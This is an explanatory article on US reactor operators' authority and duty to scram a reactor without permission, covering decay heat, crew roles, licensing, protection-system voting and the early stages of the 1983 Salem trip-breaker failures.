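# Reactor operators' authority and duty to scram without permission, and whether AI operators could hold a similar duty

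## What is a scram, and who works in a reactor control room?

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. The plant's protection system can start a scram automatically when a measured value passes a set limit, and a person in the control room can start one by hand. In the United States, that person holds an individual license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian reactors, and has the legal authority to trip the reactor without first asking the company's managers.

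### How a scram stops the chain reaction

Most American power reactors run on uranium enriched so that 3.5 to 5 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-236, which is highly unstable and splits about four times in five. Each split, or fission, releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The rest leak out of the core or enter materials that absorb them without splitting. Power holds steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Engineers call this state criticality, and it is normal for a running reactor.

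Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing them into the core leaves fewer neutrons to cause fission, so power falls; pulling them out raises it. Operators normally move the rods slowly and deliberately. In a scram the rods go in fast, taking two to four seconds according to the NRC's training text *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. In a pressurized water reactor, where high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling, they drop in from above. In a boiling water reactor, which makes its steam inside the core, they enter from below. A little fission continues afterwards, but the chain reaction no longer sustains itself and power has dropped steeply.

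The speed matters because the fuel can quickly reach damaging temperatures if the cooling water stops carrying heat away while the chain reaction is running. A scram stops the chain reaction, which is the main source of heat. At full power, the average fuel pellet is at about 1,400°F (760°C), and the cladding, the metal tube around the pellets, is at about 650°F (340°C). The NRC says cladding damage may begin at 1,800°F (980°C) and expects significant fuel damage if temperatures stay above 2,200°F (1,200°C).

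### Decay heat

A scram removes about 93 percent of a reactor's normal heat output. The rest comes from the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind, which give off heat as they decay, both before and after the scram. Operators cannot switch this heat off.

A week after the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany published estimates of the damaged reactors' decay heat in *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors* (2011). The megawatt figures below are for Unit 2 or Unit 3, which were the same size.

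| Time after the scram | Share of full thermal power | Heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 6.60% | 156.8 |
| 1 minute | 3.21% | 76.2 |
| 44 minutes | 1.37% | 32.5 |
| About 5 hours | 0.92% | 21.9 |
| About 17 hours | 0.73% | 17.3 |
| About 29 hours | 0.65% | 15.5 |
| 1 year | 0.21% | 5.0 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a handbook chapter for people who work at reactors, gives rounder numbers: roughly 7 percent at shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. The figures differ partly because of rounding and partly because decay heat depends on how hard and how long the reactor ran beforehand. A fair rule of thumb is 7 percent at shutdown, 1.5 to 2 percent after an hour, and a little under 1 percent after a day.

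One percent of a large plant's 3-gigawatt thermal output is 30 million watts of heat, as the reactor engineer Nick Touran (2011) points out. One of the backup pump systems on boiling water reactors exists largely to replace the water that this heat boils off. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* lists its capacity as 90 to 180 cubic meters an hour, depending on the size of the reactor.

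The decline also slows down, which is easy to miss. The Energy Department's handbook offers a rough formula that treats the whole core as if it had a single half-life:

$$Q = Q_0 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Here $Q_0$ is the decay heat at shutdown, $t$ the time since then and $h$ the half-life. In its worked example, the half-life is one hour, and 8.4 megawatts falls to about 2 kilowatts in twelve hours. The heat in a real power reactor lasts much longer because the core holds hundreds of radioactive substances, and the long-lived ones remain after the short-lived ones have gone. In KIT's table, the heat falls by only about 20% in the twelve hours between hour 5 and hour 17. So somebody has to keep the core cool for days and weeks after the rods go in.

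Fukushima is the standard example. The three running reactors scrammed as designed when the earthquake struck, and their cooling worked. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes later and flooded pumps, electrical panels and emergency generators. The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) estimates that core damage in Unit 1 came four to seven hours after the earthquake, when by KIT's figures the core was producing only about 1 percent of its full power. Core damage came later in Units 2 and 3 because some of their cooling kept running. *The embers of fission*, from the French physics site La Radioactivité, ranks cooling failure after an emergency shutdown as the leading cause of serious reactor accidents, ahead of loss of control over fission. The ranking rests on very few accidents (it names Fukushima and Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident in Pennsylvania),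 but the physics also supports it.

A scram makes the reactor safer, though the crew must still remove decay heat afterward. That heat is not a reason to delay a scram, because waiting does not make it go away, and while the reactor runs, the cooling system has to remove its full heat output.

### The crew and its chain of command

The NRC teaches its inspectors how a typical control room works, and its *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* describes the roles at a boiling water plant. Titles and procedures vary from company to company.

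Reactor operators work the panels, and a unit (one reactor and its equipment) typically has two of them on shift. One is the "operator at the controls", who watches the instruments, makes routine adjustments to power, pressure and water level, and cannot leave the area until another operator takes over. The other, the balance-of-plant operator, runs tests and handles the procedures that would distract the first. Both take direction from the unit supervisor, a senior reactor operator who commands the unit and gives the orders when something goes wrong. The unit supervisor reports to the shift manager, who also holds a senior license, represents management on the shift and answers for the safe operation of the whole plant. The shift manager also declares an emergency and runs the response until a designated manager takes over.

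Out in the plant, operators without a license read gauges and work equipment, and the reactor operators coordinate what they do.

The shift technical advisor is outside this chain of command. The NRC created the position after Three Mile Island so that every shift would have someone with a grounding in reactor physics and thermodynamics. When conditions become abnormal, the advisor assesses them independently and advises the crew, which remains under the unit supervisor's command. The job does not require a license, though many companies fill it with a senior reactor operator.

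The NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a set of training slides, gives the minimum crew for a single unit at power: two senior reactor operators, two reactor operators, a technical advisor within ten minutes of the control room, and two floor operators. At least one senior reactor operator and one reactor operator must be in the control room. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the plant may run short-handed for up to two hours while the company finds a replacement.

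The crew also controls access to the room. Most visitors need the unit supervisor's permission to enter, and the unit supervisor or shift manager can order people out. A visitor also needs the agreement of the operator at the controls to step into the area next to the panels. Upper management and NRC staff can enter the control room without asking, but only licensed people and trainees under direct supervision may work the controls.

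### Two kinds of license

The regulations call the company that holds the plant's license the facility licensee. Operators and senior operators hold individual licenses under Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses* (1987). An operator's license allows a person to handle the controls, meaning any mechanism that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink). A senior operator's license also allows its holder to direct other licensed operators. Each license covers only the facility or facilities it names, and the holder cannot transfer it.

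Candidates can apply only through their employer, which must ask the NRC to examine them, certify that they have completed its training, and show that it needs another operator. Before the test, each candidate must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that change reactivity or power, either on the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it.

The written examination covers 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures. Candidates for a senior license are tested on seven more, including the technical specifications (the legally binding limits on the plant's operation) and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a session, normally on a simulator, in which the candidate must recognize and respond to alarms, handle abnormal conditions and work as part of a control room team. The company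 may write and grade the written examination, but the NRC must approve it first. A candidate who fails must wait two months to reapply, six months after a second failure, and two years after each later one.

Keeping the license takes continuing work:

- **Time on shift.** An operator has to stand at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator before going back to the controls.
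- **Requalification.** Training runs in cycles of no more than two years, with a comprehensive written examination and an operating test every year. The standard program has operators practice a plant shutdown annually. Over each two-year cycle they also practice a reactor trip, control rods that will not move, and the loss of a channel in the protection system.
- **Fitness.** A physician examines every operator every two years. Operators at power reactors also take part in drug and alcohol testing.

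The license lasts six years, but the NRC can revoke, suspend or modify it sooner. Grounds include false statements in the application, violations of the license or the regulations, drug use, and any conduct the agency judges hazardous to safe operation. Willful violations can bring criminal penalties. Operators are therefore personally accountable to the government, regardless of what happens to the company.

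This independence is limited, which matters for any argument that the license protects operators. The employer cannot revoke a license, but the license expires when the employment ends or when the company determines that the person no longer needs it. Unlike a doctor, who is still a doctor after leaving a hospital, a reactor operator who leaves the plant has to qualify again with a new employer's backing. These rules were in force in July 2026. The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that month, but Power Magazine's list of the affected parts does not include Part 55.

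### An ordinary manual trip

Suppose the water level in a boiling water reactor starts to fall. A horn sounds and a labelled tile, one of several hundred on the panel, flashes. The reactor operator silences the horn and reports the alarm to the unit supervisor. The supervisor repeats the report back, and the operator confirms that it is correct. The operator takes any immediate action the alarm calls for, looks for other alarms that came in at the same time, and checks the reading against a second instrument.

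In routine operation, the unit supervisor approves every change in reactivity, and a second licensed operator checks it before anyone moves a control. The NRC manual doesn't require the supervisor's approval in emergencies. It also lists manual scram among the conservative actions that all licensed operators should take in abnormal reactor conditions. If the level keeps falling, the operator announces the scram and uses the manual trip control on the main panel, which is a set of buttons or a switch depending on the plant.

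After a scram, the operators first check that the rods are fully in and that reactor power is dropping. If rods have stuck, the crew can stop the reaction in other ways, such as pumping in boron, which absorbs neutrons. The operators then check that the decay heat is being removed. They monitor water level and pressure, and make sure that pumps are feeding the reactor, the steam has somewhere to go, and the equipment has electrical power.

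A trip sets off alarms across the panels. The crew usually reports every alarm, but after a trip operators acknowledge each one and report only those that indicate failing safety equipment or worsening conditions. The unit supervisor leads the crew through the emergency procedure and, when there is a pause, gathers everyone for a short briefing on what has happened, the plant's condition and what to do next. During the briefing, the supervisor asks each person for anything the others have missed. If the event meets the reporting threshold, the shift manager notifies plant management and the NRC.

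## May an operator trip the reactor without asking, and when must they?

At an American nuclear plant, a licensed operator may trip the reactor without asking anyone, and in some conditions must. This authority and duty are set out in the plant's written procedures. Federal regulations require the company to run the plant by such procedures and limit who may work the controls, but no federal regulation explicitly grants the authority or imposes the duty.

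### The controls belong to licensed people

Every operator's license carries the twelve conditions in section 55.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses*. Most concern fitness, training and time on shift. None mentions tripping a reactor or needing permission to do it. The closest is a general duty to follow the NRC's applicable rules, regulations and orders, along with any other condition the agency imposes to protect health or reduce danger to life or property.

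The facility licensee has its own license conditions in section 50.54, the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, and five of the section's paragraphs deal with the people at the controls. Paragraphs (i), (k) and (m) are the legal basis for the rules already described on who may work the controls and who must be in the control room. Paragraph (j) requires the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls before anyone moves equipment other than the controls that could affect the reactor's power. Paragraph (l) requires the licensee to name the people who direct the operators, and those people must hold senior licenses.

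As a result, someone who can trip the reactor is always within reach of the controls. A plant manager without a license cannot lawfully withdraw a rod. An engineer elsewhere in the plant needs the operator's consent to adjust a valve that would change reactor power.

These paragraphs apply to plants licensed under the long-standing rules; the 2026 rules in Part 53, for new designs, are separate. They do not give operators full discretion, since paragraph (l) places them under a senior operator's direction. The five paragraphs do not settle what happens when an operator wants to trip the reactor and the senior operator wants to wait.

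The NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) requires the operator to be capable of acting to prevent "any progress toward a condition that might be unsafe". The operator therefore needs a clear view of the panels and access to them. The operator must not leave the area, except that in an emergency they may step away briefly to check an alarm or take corrective action, as long as they stay inside the control room. One person may not cover two reactors at once.

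The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2008) announced a third revision of this guidance, whose title also includes the senior operators in the control room. The 1976 text doesn't discuss permission, but requiring operators to telephone a manager first would be hard to reconcile with their being able to start "prompt corrective action."

### "Without requiring permission"

According to the NRC manual for inspectors, a company's conduct-of-operations procedure, which sets out how a crew works, typically calls for operators to take three actions promptly and "without requiring permission". They trip the reactor by hand whenever its safety is in jeopardy, start safety systems that should have started automatically but didn't, and take over from a failed automatic controller when the plant needs steadying quickly. The manual describes typical practice, so it doesn't bind any particular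 plant.

The Energy Department's guidance for its own nuclear facilities is plainer. Under the DOE (1993) standard, operators in an emergency take the immediate actions needed to protect people and the plant "without having prior approval", then promptly inform their supervisors. This applies to emergencies in general, not specifically to reactor trips.

Niagara Mohawk's *Administrative Procedure AP-4.0* (1991), which governed operations at the two-reactor Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, gives three ranks a duty to shut down the reactor. The reactor operator and the chief shift operator, who holds the same kind of license and coordinates the work in the control room, must each shut it down "when the safety of the reactor is in jeopardy". They must also do so when a reading has passed any setpoint of the reactor protection system without triggering an automatic shutdown. (The reactor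 protection system is the set of sensors, logic and breakers that detects unsafe conditions and scrams the reactor, and a setpoint is the measured value at which it should act.) The station shift supervisor, who holds a senior license, directs a shutdown in the same circumstances. Since each rank has the duty separately, a shutdown doesn't depend on the supervisor noticing the problem first.

The Nine Mile Point procedure doesn't include the phrase "without permission", and two lines in it could make a cautious operator hesitate. Reactor operators need the chief shift operator's concurrence to work controls that directly affect reactivity. Staff also need the shift supervisor's permission for operations that could affect the station's process systems, "except in an extreme emergency". A trip affects reactivity, so an operator who reads the procedure literally might think someone else has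 to agree to it.

The shutdown duty is more naturally read as free of that condition. It is a separate item that doesn't mention the condition, and it would make little sense to require an operator to step in when the automatic trip has failed but make them wait for a colleague first. The wording still leaves real doubt, which a procedure can avoid by using the explicit wording in the NRC manual.

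A company must have such a procedure. Federal quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50, require written procedures for safety-related systems, and a plant's technical specifications require them for administrative matters, normal operation, alarms and emergencies. The cover of the Nine Mile Point procedure is labeled "Technical Specification Required". The technical specifications are legally binding, so a crew that disregards the procedure may put the company in breach of its license. But the company writes the procedure and can change it. The 1991 version was the eighteenth revision.

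Many companies work from an industry standard that the American Nuclear Society began drafting in 1969. Niagara Mohawk lists the 1982 edition among its references, so its wording probably draws partly on the standard. The current version is *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012). It is based on the idea that the person doing a task is responsible for its quality, and that a separate quality department can't take over that responsibility.

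Using the standard is voluntary, but the NRC gives it some weight by endorsing particular editions. The NRC endorsed the 1976 edition, known as N18.7. The society later revised the standard to include administrative lessons from the Three Mile Island accident and published the new edition in 1982. The NRC never endorsed that edition or those of 1988, 1994 and 2006, and the industry kept using the 1976 text as the endorsed one.

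The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (2013), also called Regulatory Guide 1.33, endorsed the 2012 edition. Existing plants may keep following the older guide as long as their licensing basis (the set of commitments behind their license) doesn't change. A company may also propose a different way of meeting the federal rules. NRC staff can treat a departure from the guide as a violation only if the guide is part of that plant's licensing basis.

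The operator's authority is well founded, but no single authoritative sentence states it. The federal code requires the plant to have procedures and to keep a licensed person at the controls, and the company decides how clearly those procedures give that person the power to act alone.

### When the operator has no choice

Under the Nine Mile Point procedure, if reactor pressure passes its setpoint and the rods don't move, that one reading is enough to require the operator to shut the reactor down. The operator doesn't first need to work out why the automatic trip failed or whether the pressure would have done any damage.

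When operators suspect that a gauge is wrong, Niagara Mohawk expects them to use a second instrument if there is one, and otherwise to rely on the reading they have. They must act on what the instruments show unless someone has proved the reading incorrect, so suspicion alone doesn't excuse them from the duty to trip the reactor.

Procedures can also require a trip for conditions that don't involve a protection system setpoint. Each alarm has a response procedure that lists likely causes and the action to take, and the abnormal and emergency procedures have their own thresholds. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's reforms introduced emergency procedures based on symptoms. A crew using them responds to what it can see, such as a falling water level, without first having to identify the accident causing it. This makes a duty to trip easier to carry out, because the trigger is a reading on the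 panel.

Equipment sometimes degrades without crossing any threshold. For example, a pump may vibrate more than usual while every reading stays within limits. At a typical company, according to the NRC manual, a team from operations and engineering then weighs the risks and decides what extra monitoring the crew should do. The team also sets interim action levels, which the plant would reach before the ordinary threshold, and decides what the crew will do at each one. Operations or plant management approves the plan.

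Managers therefore help decide when the crew acts, but they do so in advance and in writing. Once the plant reaches an agreed level, the crew carries out the agreed action. The operator still has the ordinary duty to shut down the reactor if its safety is in jeopardy before then.

The duty to shut down a reactor that the operator believes is in danger is harder to define than the duty tied to setpoints. Niagara Mohawk's procedure puts both in the same sentence, as equal responsibilities, so the operator must act on that belief. But whether the reactor is in danger is the operator's judgment at the time, so in practice the duty works as a power. The operator can trip the reactor on an honest belief before any instrument has confirmed it, and the procedure doesn't require the belief to turn out correct.

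The same vagueness makes the duty hard to enforce. If a crew keeps the reactor running when conditions look worrying, an investigator has to show that the operators knew, or should have known, that safety was in jeopardy. A reading that passes a setpoint leaves much better evidence. At Nine Mile Point, operators had to mark the time of significant events on the recorder charts whenever possible and write unusual conditions in the control room log, which the company treated as a legal document admissible in court. An investigator could compare when a reading passed its limit with when somebody tripped the reactor.

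### Why a trip needs no emergency exemption

Paragraph (x) of section 50.54, a federal rule, lets a plant's staff depart from a license condition or a technical specification in an emergency. The departure must be reasonable and necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the license that would protect people adequately. The crew doesn't need the NRC's approval beforehand, but the company must report the departure as soon as practical and within an hour at most. The crew's power to trip the reactor does not come from this rule, although it is easy to assume that it does.

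An operator who trips the reactor in line with the plant's procedures stays within the license and needs no exemption from it. The technical specifications limit how the company may run the reactor, and the procedures call for the shutdown. Paragraph (x) is for harder cases, such as when a crew can keep the core cool only by using equipment in a way that the technical specifications forbid.

Whether a manual trip counts as a departure matters because paragraph (y) requires a departure to be "approved, as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator". If it did count, a reactor operator would need a senior operator's approval for every manual trip.

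Paragraph (y) also lets the decision move up to management. According to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice issued for comment, the agency said when it adopted the rule in 1983 that any senior operator for the unit could decide to depart from the license, but that the decision would pass to more senior company staff if they were available. The agency repeated this to Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, in 1986.

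In 2004, NRC staff approved an industry template for security plans in which the emergency director, the highest-ranking company official in an emergency, needed a senior operator's approval before departing from the license. Some people in the industry asked whether this contradicted the earlier position. The NRC answered in 2008 that companies may require two people to agree, but the rule doesn't require it. A more senior manager can make the decision without holding a license and without a senior operator's agreement.

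The highest-ranking person therefore decides whether to depart from the license, even if that person could not lawfully touch the controls, while the operator at the panel can trip the reactor no matter who else is in the building. The NRC's notice doesn't discuss trips, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Departing from the license takes the plant outside the limits that its designers and regulators worked out beforehand, so it calls for a view of the whole plant and perhaps of the surrounding area. A trip takes the reactor to a condition that the plant's designers prepared for.

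### Who commands the control room

Three Mile Island also raised the question of who is in charge during an accident. In NUREG-0737, its 1980 collection of requirements, the NRC told companies to define the shift supervisor's command responsibilities.

Under the Nine Mile Point procedure, for example, the shift supervisor keeps a broad view of anything affecting the station's safety "as a matter of highest priority" and should avoid getting drawn into operating the equipment personally. The supervisor hands over command only to a qualified replacement.

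In a serious emergency, engineers and managers gather at a technical support center away from the control panels. Niagara Mohawk allowed them to send advice and even management directions to the crew, but only people in the control room could direct anyone to operate plant equipment, so a manager who wanted a valve opened had to go through them.

This arrangement protects the crew from outside interference, but it also strengthens the supervisor's power over the operators. A strong supervisor might decide the reactor can keep running. To address that possibility, the procedure gives the reactor operator a separate duty to shut down, but it provides no way to settle an open disagreement. In practice the operator can settle it by tripping the reactor, since the supervisor cannot immediately undo a trip.

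### Restarting takes more people than stopping

At Nine Mile Point, the company dealt with shutting down and starting up in quite different ways.

| | Shutting down in an unsafe condition | Restarting after an unscheduled shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A reactor operator, the chief shift operator or the station shift supervisor | The plant manager |
| Grounds | Safety is in jeopardy, or a reading has passed a setpoint without an automatic shutdown | The plant meets four criteria |
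| When the plant manager hears of it | Afterwards, at the shift's earliest convenience | Before it happens |

To meet the four criteria for a restart, the staff must find that the station is in a safe condition, establish and understand the cause of the shutdown, decide whether anything needs correcting and correct it, and verify that the safety systems operated automatically as expected.

The company could also restart the reactor without knowing why it had stopped, provided a review committee had examined the event and authorized the restart. This may be sensible when a fault has left no trace, since the company would otherwise have to keep the plant shut indefinitely.

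Section 50.54(m) of the federal rules also requires a senior operator to be at the facility during recovery from an unplanned shutdown, refueling, and the first start-up. At other times during operation, that paragraph allows the senior operator to be on call instead. This difference has mattered less for power reactors since 1984, because a stricter staffing rule requires a senior operator in the control room of any running unit.

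The case for treating a trip and a restart differently rests on the consequences of a mistake and the time available to decide. A needless trip means lost output and a restart, but if a trip is necessary, the fuel may overheat while the operator waits for a manager's permission. A restart is never urgent for the safety of the core, so a day of review costs money without adding danger to the core.

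Operators know, however, that because of the review, tripping the reactor commits the company to an investigation and lets other people decide when to restart. Operators might find the decision easier if they could reverse it five minutes later.

Companies also guard against accidental trips. The NRC manual describes concurrent verification, in which a second qualified person checks an action as the first carries it out, and the second person then signs for it. Crews use it where a mistake would be irreversible, and the manual's example is work that would trip the unit if done wrongly. A deliberate manual trip in an emergency needs only one person.

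Operators have much less freedom to switch protection off than to trip the reactor. At Niagara Mohawk, one person could shut the reactor down on judgment alone, but staff could override an automatic safety feature only if they had evidence that it wasn't doing its job, or that letting it continue would cause or prolong an unsafe condition.

### The international guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many countries draw on for their own rules. Its 2022 safety guide *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-76) divides the authority differently from the Nine Mile Point procedure.

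The guide gives the shift supervisor its broadest power. Under paragraph 3.2, the supervisor takes on the plant manager's responsibilities outside normal working hours, and should have authority to resolve "any problem that might affect the safe operation of the plant". The supervisor may also take over a control room operator's duties if safety requires it and both the operating procedures and the national regulator's requirements allow it.

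Under paragraph 3.6, operators' duties include tripping the reactor if the automatic trip fails, or in other cases set out in the operating procedures, and starting safety systems that have failed to start automatically. The paragraph has no separate item for an operator who simply judges the reactor to be in danger. In a country that followed the guide exactly, an operator could trip the reactor on that judgment only if the plant's own procedures allowed it.

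The guide ties the operator more closely to written instructions than the American texts do, and leaves more of the open-ended judgment to the supervisor. The difference may be small in practice, because a procedure can include a line about safety being in jeopardy, and the IAEA's higher-level requirements call on companies to encourage staff to question what they see and make conservative decisions.

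Countries may also differ in whether they license individual operators. The IAEA recommends that at least one authorized reactor operator be at the controls at all times, but notes that only some states license certain shift positions. In other states, an operator may have no personal government license to lose. The guide's recommendations bind member states only if they adopt them, or in projects that the IAEA assists.

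### What an operator risks

American regulations set no fixed penalty for failing to trip the reactor, but an operator can be penalized for violating section 55.53, which requires each operator personally to follow the NRC's rules and orders. An operator who saw a reading pass its setpoint without an automatic trip and did nothing could lose their license, either for a violation or for hazardous conduct, and could face criminal penalties if the violation was willful.

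The employer can also impose sanctions. The shift manager is responsible for crew discipline, and the company decides whether an operator keeps the job that the license depends on. NRC examiners also look closely at how operators use procedures, so an operator who habitually waits too long could lose a license because of simulator performance before the habit causes any harm in the plant.

Individual penalties are hard to reconcile with the "no blame" culture the IAEA encourages, in which staff can report errors without fear. The two can coexist if the regulator saves its heaviest sanctions for deliberate misconduct, as American law does with criminal penalties. Even so, an operator who hesitated for an understandable reason may not feel safe describing it frankly.

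Neither section 55.53 nor section 50.54 makes it a breach to shut down a reactor that could safely have kept running, so on paper an operator in doubt runs a greater legal risk by waiting than by tripping the reactor. The regulations don't determine how the company will treat an operator whose caution lost it a day's output.

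## How do automatic trips and operators back each other up?

Operators rarely have to trip the reactor themselves, because the reactor protection system normally does it first. They are the backup when the automatic trip fails or when no setpoint covers the problem. The automatic trip also backs up operators who are slow, busy or mistaken. This arrangement works well only if no single fault can disable both.

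### From a sensor to the falling rods

The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text on a common type of pressurized water reactor, describes how the protection system responds to high pressure. Four channels measure the pressure of the cooling water, each with its own sensor, power supply and wiring route. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a setpoint of 2,385 pounds per square inch. If the reading is higher, the bistable's output drops to zero.

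That output feeds relays in two separate logic cabinets, known as train A and train B. If one channel passes the setpoint, a contact opens in each cabinet and nothing else happens. If a second channel also passes it, each train cuts power to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. These two reactor trip breakers sit one after the other on the line that powers the control rod drives. If either opens, the drives lose power and the rods fall into the core.

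Each automatic step works by cutting power, so a channel that loses power counts as a vote to trip. The manual describes loss of power as the most likely kind of failure. The design offers less protection against a mechanical part that sticks.

High pressure is one trip signal among many. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* lists 16 for a typical plant, including these:

| Signal | Votes needed | Purpose of the trip |
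|---|---|---|
| High neutron level at full power | 2 of 4 sensors | Limit the reactor's maximum power |
| High neutron level at very low power | 1 of 2 sensors | Prevent an accidental rise in power |
| High pressure | 2 of 4 sensors | Protect the cooling system from bursting |
| Low coolant flow | 2 of 3 sensors in any one loop | Keep enough water moving to cool the core |
| Turbine shutdown | 2 of 3 oil-pressure signals, or all 4 steam valves shut | Stop making heat that the turbine can't use |

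A disturbance that requires a trip generally sets off at least three different signals, according to *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of Westinghouse protection systems for the NRC. So if all the pressure channels failed, another measurement would probably still trip the reactor.

### Why setpoints sit below safety limits

The high-pressure setpoint is about 2,400 psi, including atmospheric pressure. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* gives the cooling system's design pressure as 2,500 psi on the same scale, and the system's safety valves are meant to keep the pressure below 2,750 psi. The trip therefore occurs about 100 psi below the design pressure and 350 psi below the upper limit.

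Engineers need that margin because a trip takes time. The signal has to pass through the electronics, the breakers have to open, and the rods then need a few seconds to fall. The reactor keeps producing heat during this time, so a reading that crosses the setpoint will usually keep climbing. A plant's safety analysis allows for slow equipment by assuming longer response times than engineers measured in start-up tests at several plants. The margin is also needed because sensors drift between calibrations.

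A setpoint can also be too conservative. Relief valves open before the pressure reaches the trip level, so that an ordinary surge doesn't shut the plant down. If the setpoint were much lower, the reactor would trip during disturbances that the valves could handle.

### Why a trip runs to completion

A bistable resets itself as soon as its reading returns to the safe side of the setpoint, but the trip breakers stay open until someone closes them. The first rods to enter the core may bring the pressure down before the rest have finished falling. If the breakers closed automatically when the reading returned to normal, they could restore power to the drives partway through the scram, with the original fault still present.

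A very brief signal may not start a trip. In tests at the Salem plant in New Jersey, signals shorter than 10 milliseconds could light a trip alarm in the control room without opening the breakers. The plant's owner concluded that the system was working as designed. But this meant operators could see a trip alarm when no trip was due, which affected how they behaved in 1983.

### The arithmetic of two-out-of-four voting

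Suppose that each of four channels has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, and that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four system misses the emergency only if at least three channels miss it:

$$P(\text{miss}) = 4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 0.000004$$

That is about 4 in a million. Now suppose that each channel also has a 1% chance of giving a false signal when nothing is wrong. The reactor trips needlessly if two or more channels do so together:

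$$P(\text{false trip}) = 1 - (0.99)^4 - 4(0.01)(0.99)^3 \approx 0.0006$$

That is about 0.06%. If any single channel could trip the reactor, the figure would be 3.9%. The table gives the results for other voting rules on the same assumptions.

| Rule | Emergencies missed, per million | False trips, per million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.01 | 39,404 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 592 |
| 1 from each of two pairs | 200 | 396 |
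| 3 of 4 | 592 | 4 |
| 4 of 4 | 39,404 | 0.01 |

The pairs rule is common in boiling water reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* calls it "one out of two taken twice". With these numbers, the pairs rule misses 50 times as many emergencies as two-out-of-four voting but causes about a third fewer false trips.

Testing a channel changes the rates of missed emergencies and false trips, because technicians have to take the channel out of normal service. If they set it to "trip", any one of the other three channels can shut down the reactor. The system then misses about 1 emergency in a million, but its false-trip rate rises to 3%. If they bypass the channel instead, two of the remaining three have to signal a trip to shut down the reactor. False trips become rarer than usual, but the system misses about 300 emergencies in a million, 75 times as many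 as with all four channels working. In 1986 Westinghouse got the NRC's approval for bypassing channels during tests, and for testing them every three months instead of monthly.

All of these figures depend on the channels failing independently, and real channels often don't. They contain identical parts, and the same technicians maintain them by the same procedures. Eide and colleagues estimated that a bistable fails to respond about 7.5 times in 10,000 demands. If the four pressure bistables failed independently at that rate, three or more would fail together less than twice in a billion demands. But the study estimated that a shared cause would disable at least three of them 12 times in a million demands, a rate about 7,000 times higher. Shared causes account for about 95% of the protection system's estimated chance of failure.

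### How the manual switch reaches the breakers

An operator's trip switch acts directly on the breakers. Each breaker in a Westinghouse plant has two devices that can open it. The undervoltage coil holds the breaker closed and releases it when its power is cut. The shunt coil normally has no power and opens the breaker when it receives some. A manual trip uses both devices, but until 1983 an automatic trip at Salem used only the undervoltage coil.

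The control room has two manual switches, and either one acts on both trains. A manual trip still works if the sensors, bistables or logic cards have failed. It can't overcome a mechanically jammed breaker or rods that won't move, because manual and automatic trips depend on the same breakers and rods. Newer plants can separate the two paths further. The design in the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a pair of boiling water reactors, has four divisions for automatic trips and two for manual trips.

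Under Salem's 1983 procedure, if the switch failed, operators were to try the second switch and then the separate pushbuttons for each breaker. Next they were to shut down the turbine, cut the supply to the machines that power the rod drives, and start emergency water injection. If the reactor was still running, they would send staff to trip it from elsewhere in the plant.

### What machines catch and what people catch

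People are too slow to be the main protection against a disturbance that develops within a few seconds. A sudden surge in power is the clearest case, and a loss of coolant flow at full power also leaves little time. In each of the events described below, Salem's operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant and trip it, even though they were awake, trained and standing in front of the panels.

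Other emergencies leave enough time for a person to step in. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) describes the worst case that analysts had considered for a failed scram at Salem, a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Even with the reactor still running, the pressure would stay within design limits if the turbine shut down within about a minute and a half. In a walk-through, without the noise and confusion of a real event, NRC staff found that an operator could complete all the necessary control room actions in under half a minute.

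People are better at recognizing trouble that no single reading would identify, because they can connect a report from someone out in the plant with an instrument reading that differs from the one next to it. Operators can also notice that the protection system itself has failed. To do that, they need indications that don't depend on the failed part, and they have to believe those indications, but both conditions were in doubt at Salem.

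### Salem, February 1983

Public Service Electric and Gas, the company that ran Salem's two reactors, had some warning that its trip breakers were unreliable. In August 1982, one of the Unit 2 breakers failed during a test. On January 6, 1983, Unit 2 needed to trip because a steam generator was low on water, but one of its two breakers stayed closed. The other opened, which was enough to shut down the reactor.

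Workers then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the undervoltage devices, including those on Unit 1, while a Westinghouse representative supervised. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. The work orders listed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody reviewed the quality of the work.

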